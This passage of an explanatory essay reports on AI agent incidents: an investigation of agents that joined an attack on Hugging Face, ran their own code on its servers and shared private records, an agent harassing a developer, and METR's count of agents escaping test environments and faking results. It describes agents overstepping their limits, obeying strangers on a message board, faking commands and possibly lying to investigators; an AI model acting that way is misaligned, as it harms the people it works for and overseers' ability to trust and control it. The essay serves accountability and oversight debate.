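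Some public reaction went further than the records supported. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) described agents "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm, and quoted a METR employee who had not worked on the report as calling them a "complex mini-society". Wijk and colleagues did find agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. But their recruiters often looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have. An agent in that position gave up much less than "sacrifice" suggests.

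The attack was also more than a misunderstanding about a test. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board joined in. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and shared private records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, also mentions an agent that refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious.

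The inquiry had serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though all the fakes the researchers found were small experiments.

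OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They could not run the internal model that had supplied about 95% of the attackers, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told them that the agents had received some training in working with other agents, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not follow this up.

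The records are therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week. They don't show whether reward or training text had made the agents likely to try it, or whether they would pursue such aims outside the test.

### Who is responsible

People are generally responsible for harm they could have prevented and should have foreseen. For each explanation, the table lists who is likely to be responsible and what outsiders would need to see to check it.

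| Explanation | Who could have prevented it | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote or dictated it | That person | Account records and the messages sent to the model |
| Instructions or context produced it | The operator, and the developer if ordinary instructions were enough | The full context, and every version of the instructions |
| Training text produced it | The developer, which chose the text and the later training | Samples from the base model, and a description of the text |
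| Reward produced it | The developer | Scores for similar outputs, and saved copies from during training |
| It expresses a preference | The developer, and an operator who ignored earlier signs | Repeated trials with new wording, settings and costs |
| It expresses nothing | Whoever was responsible for the cause | The evidence for that cause |

Even if a model has a preference, the people around it are still responsible. A dog may really want to bite the postman, but we still blame the owner who left the gate open. Whether the model has a preference matters more for deciding what to do next. New instructions might stop a model that is playing a part, but not one that would look for another way to get what it wants.

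Several parties can also be responsible for the same harm. X was partly right to blame users for asking Grok for sexualised images, but the users' guilt doesn't reduce the responsibility of X and xAI, which provided a system that made the images and posted them in public.

MJ Rathbun's operator bears some responsibility in all three of Shambaugh's scenarios, assuming that any human posing as the agent was the operator. If the agent acted alone, the operator was careless. In the other two scenarios, the operator acted deliberately. A court or regulator would treat carelessness differently from intent, but Shambaugh is right that the danger to the rest of us doesn't depend on the scenario, because this kind of harassment now takes little effort either way. The model's developer may share the blame if such ordinary instructions were enough to produce the attack, but nobody can say which developer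 that is. Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable for what their agents do.

### What developers would have to disclose

When a screenshot of a conversation goes viral, the developer could resolve much of the uncertainty by confirming that the conversation took place and releasing the instructions the model was given. It could also search its logs and report how many comparable conversations produced similar statements. Companies have fair reasons not to publish users' conversations, but a count would reveal very little about anyone. If the developer blames a faulty instruction, it should also report how the model behaves with and without it, and ideally let outsiders repeat the comparison.

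More serious incidents need outside investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants companies to keep track of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The Hugging Face investigators could do neither for the model behind most of the attackers.

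Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets, but they can let outsiders examine material without making it public. OpenAI gave this reason for limiting the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators had read the unredacted transcripts privately. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a crash, along with control over what they publish. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies won't agree to it.
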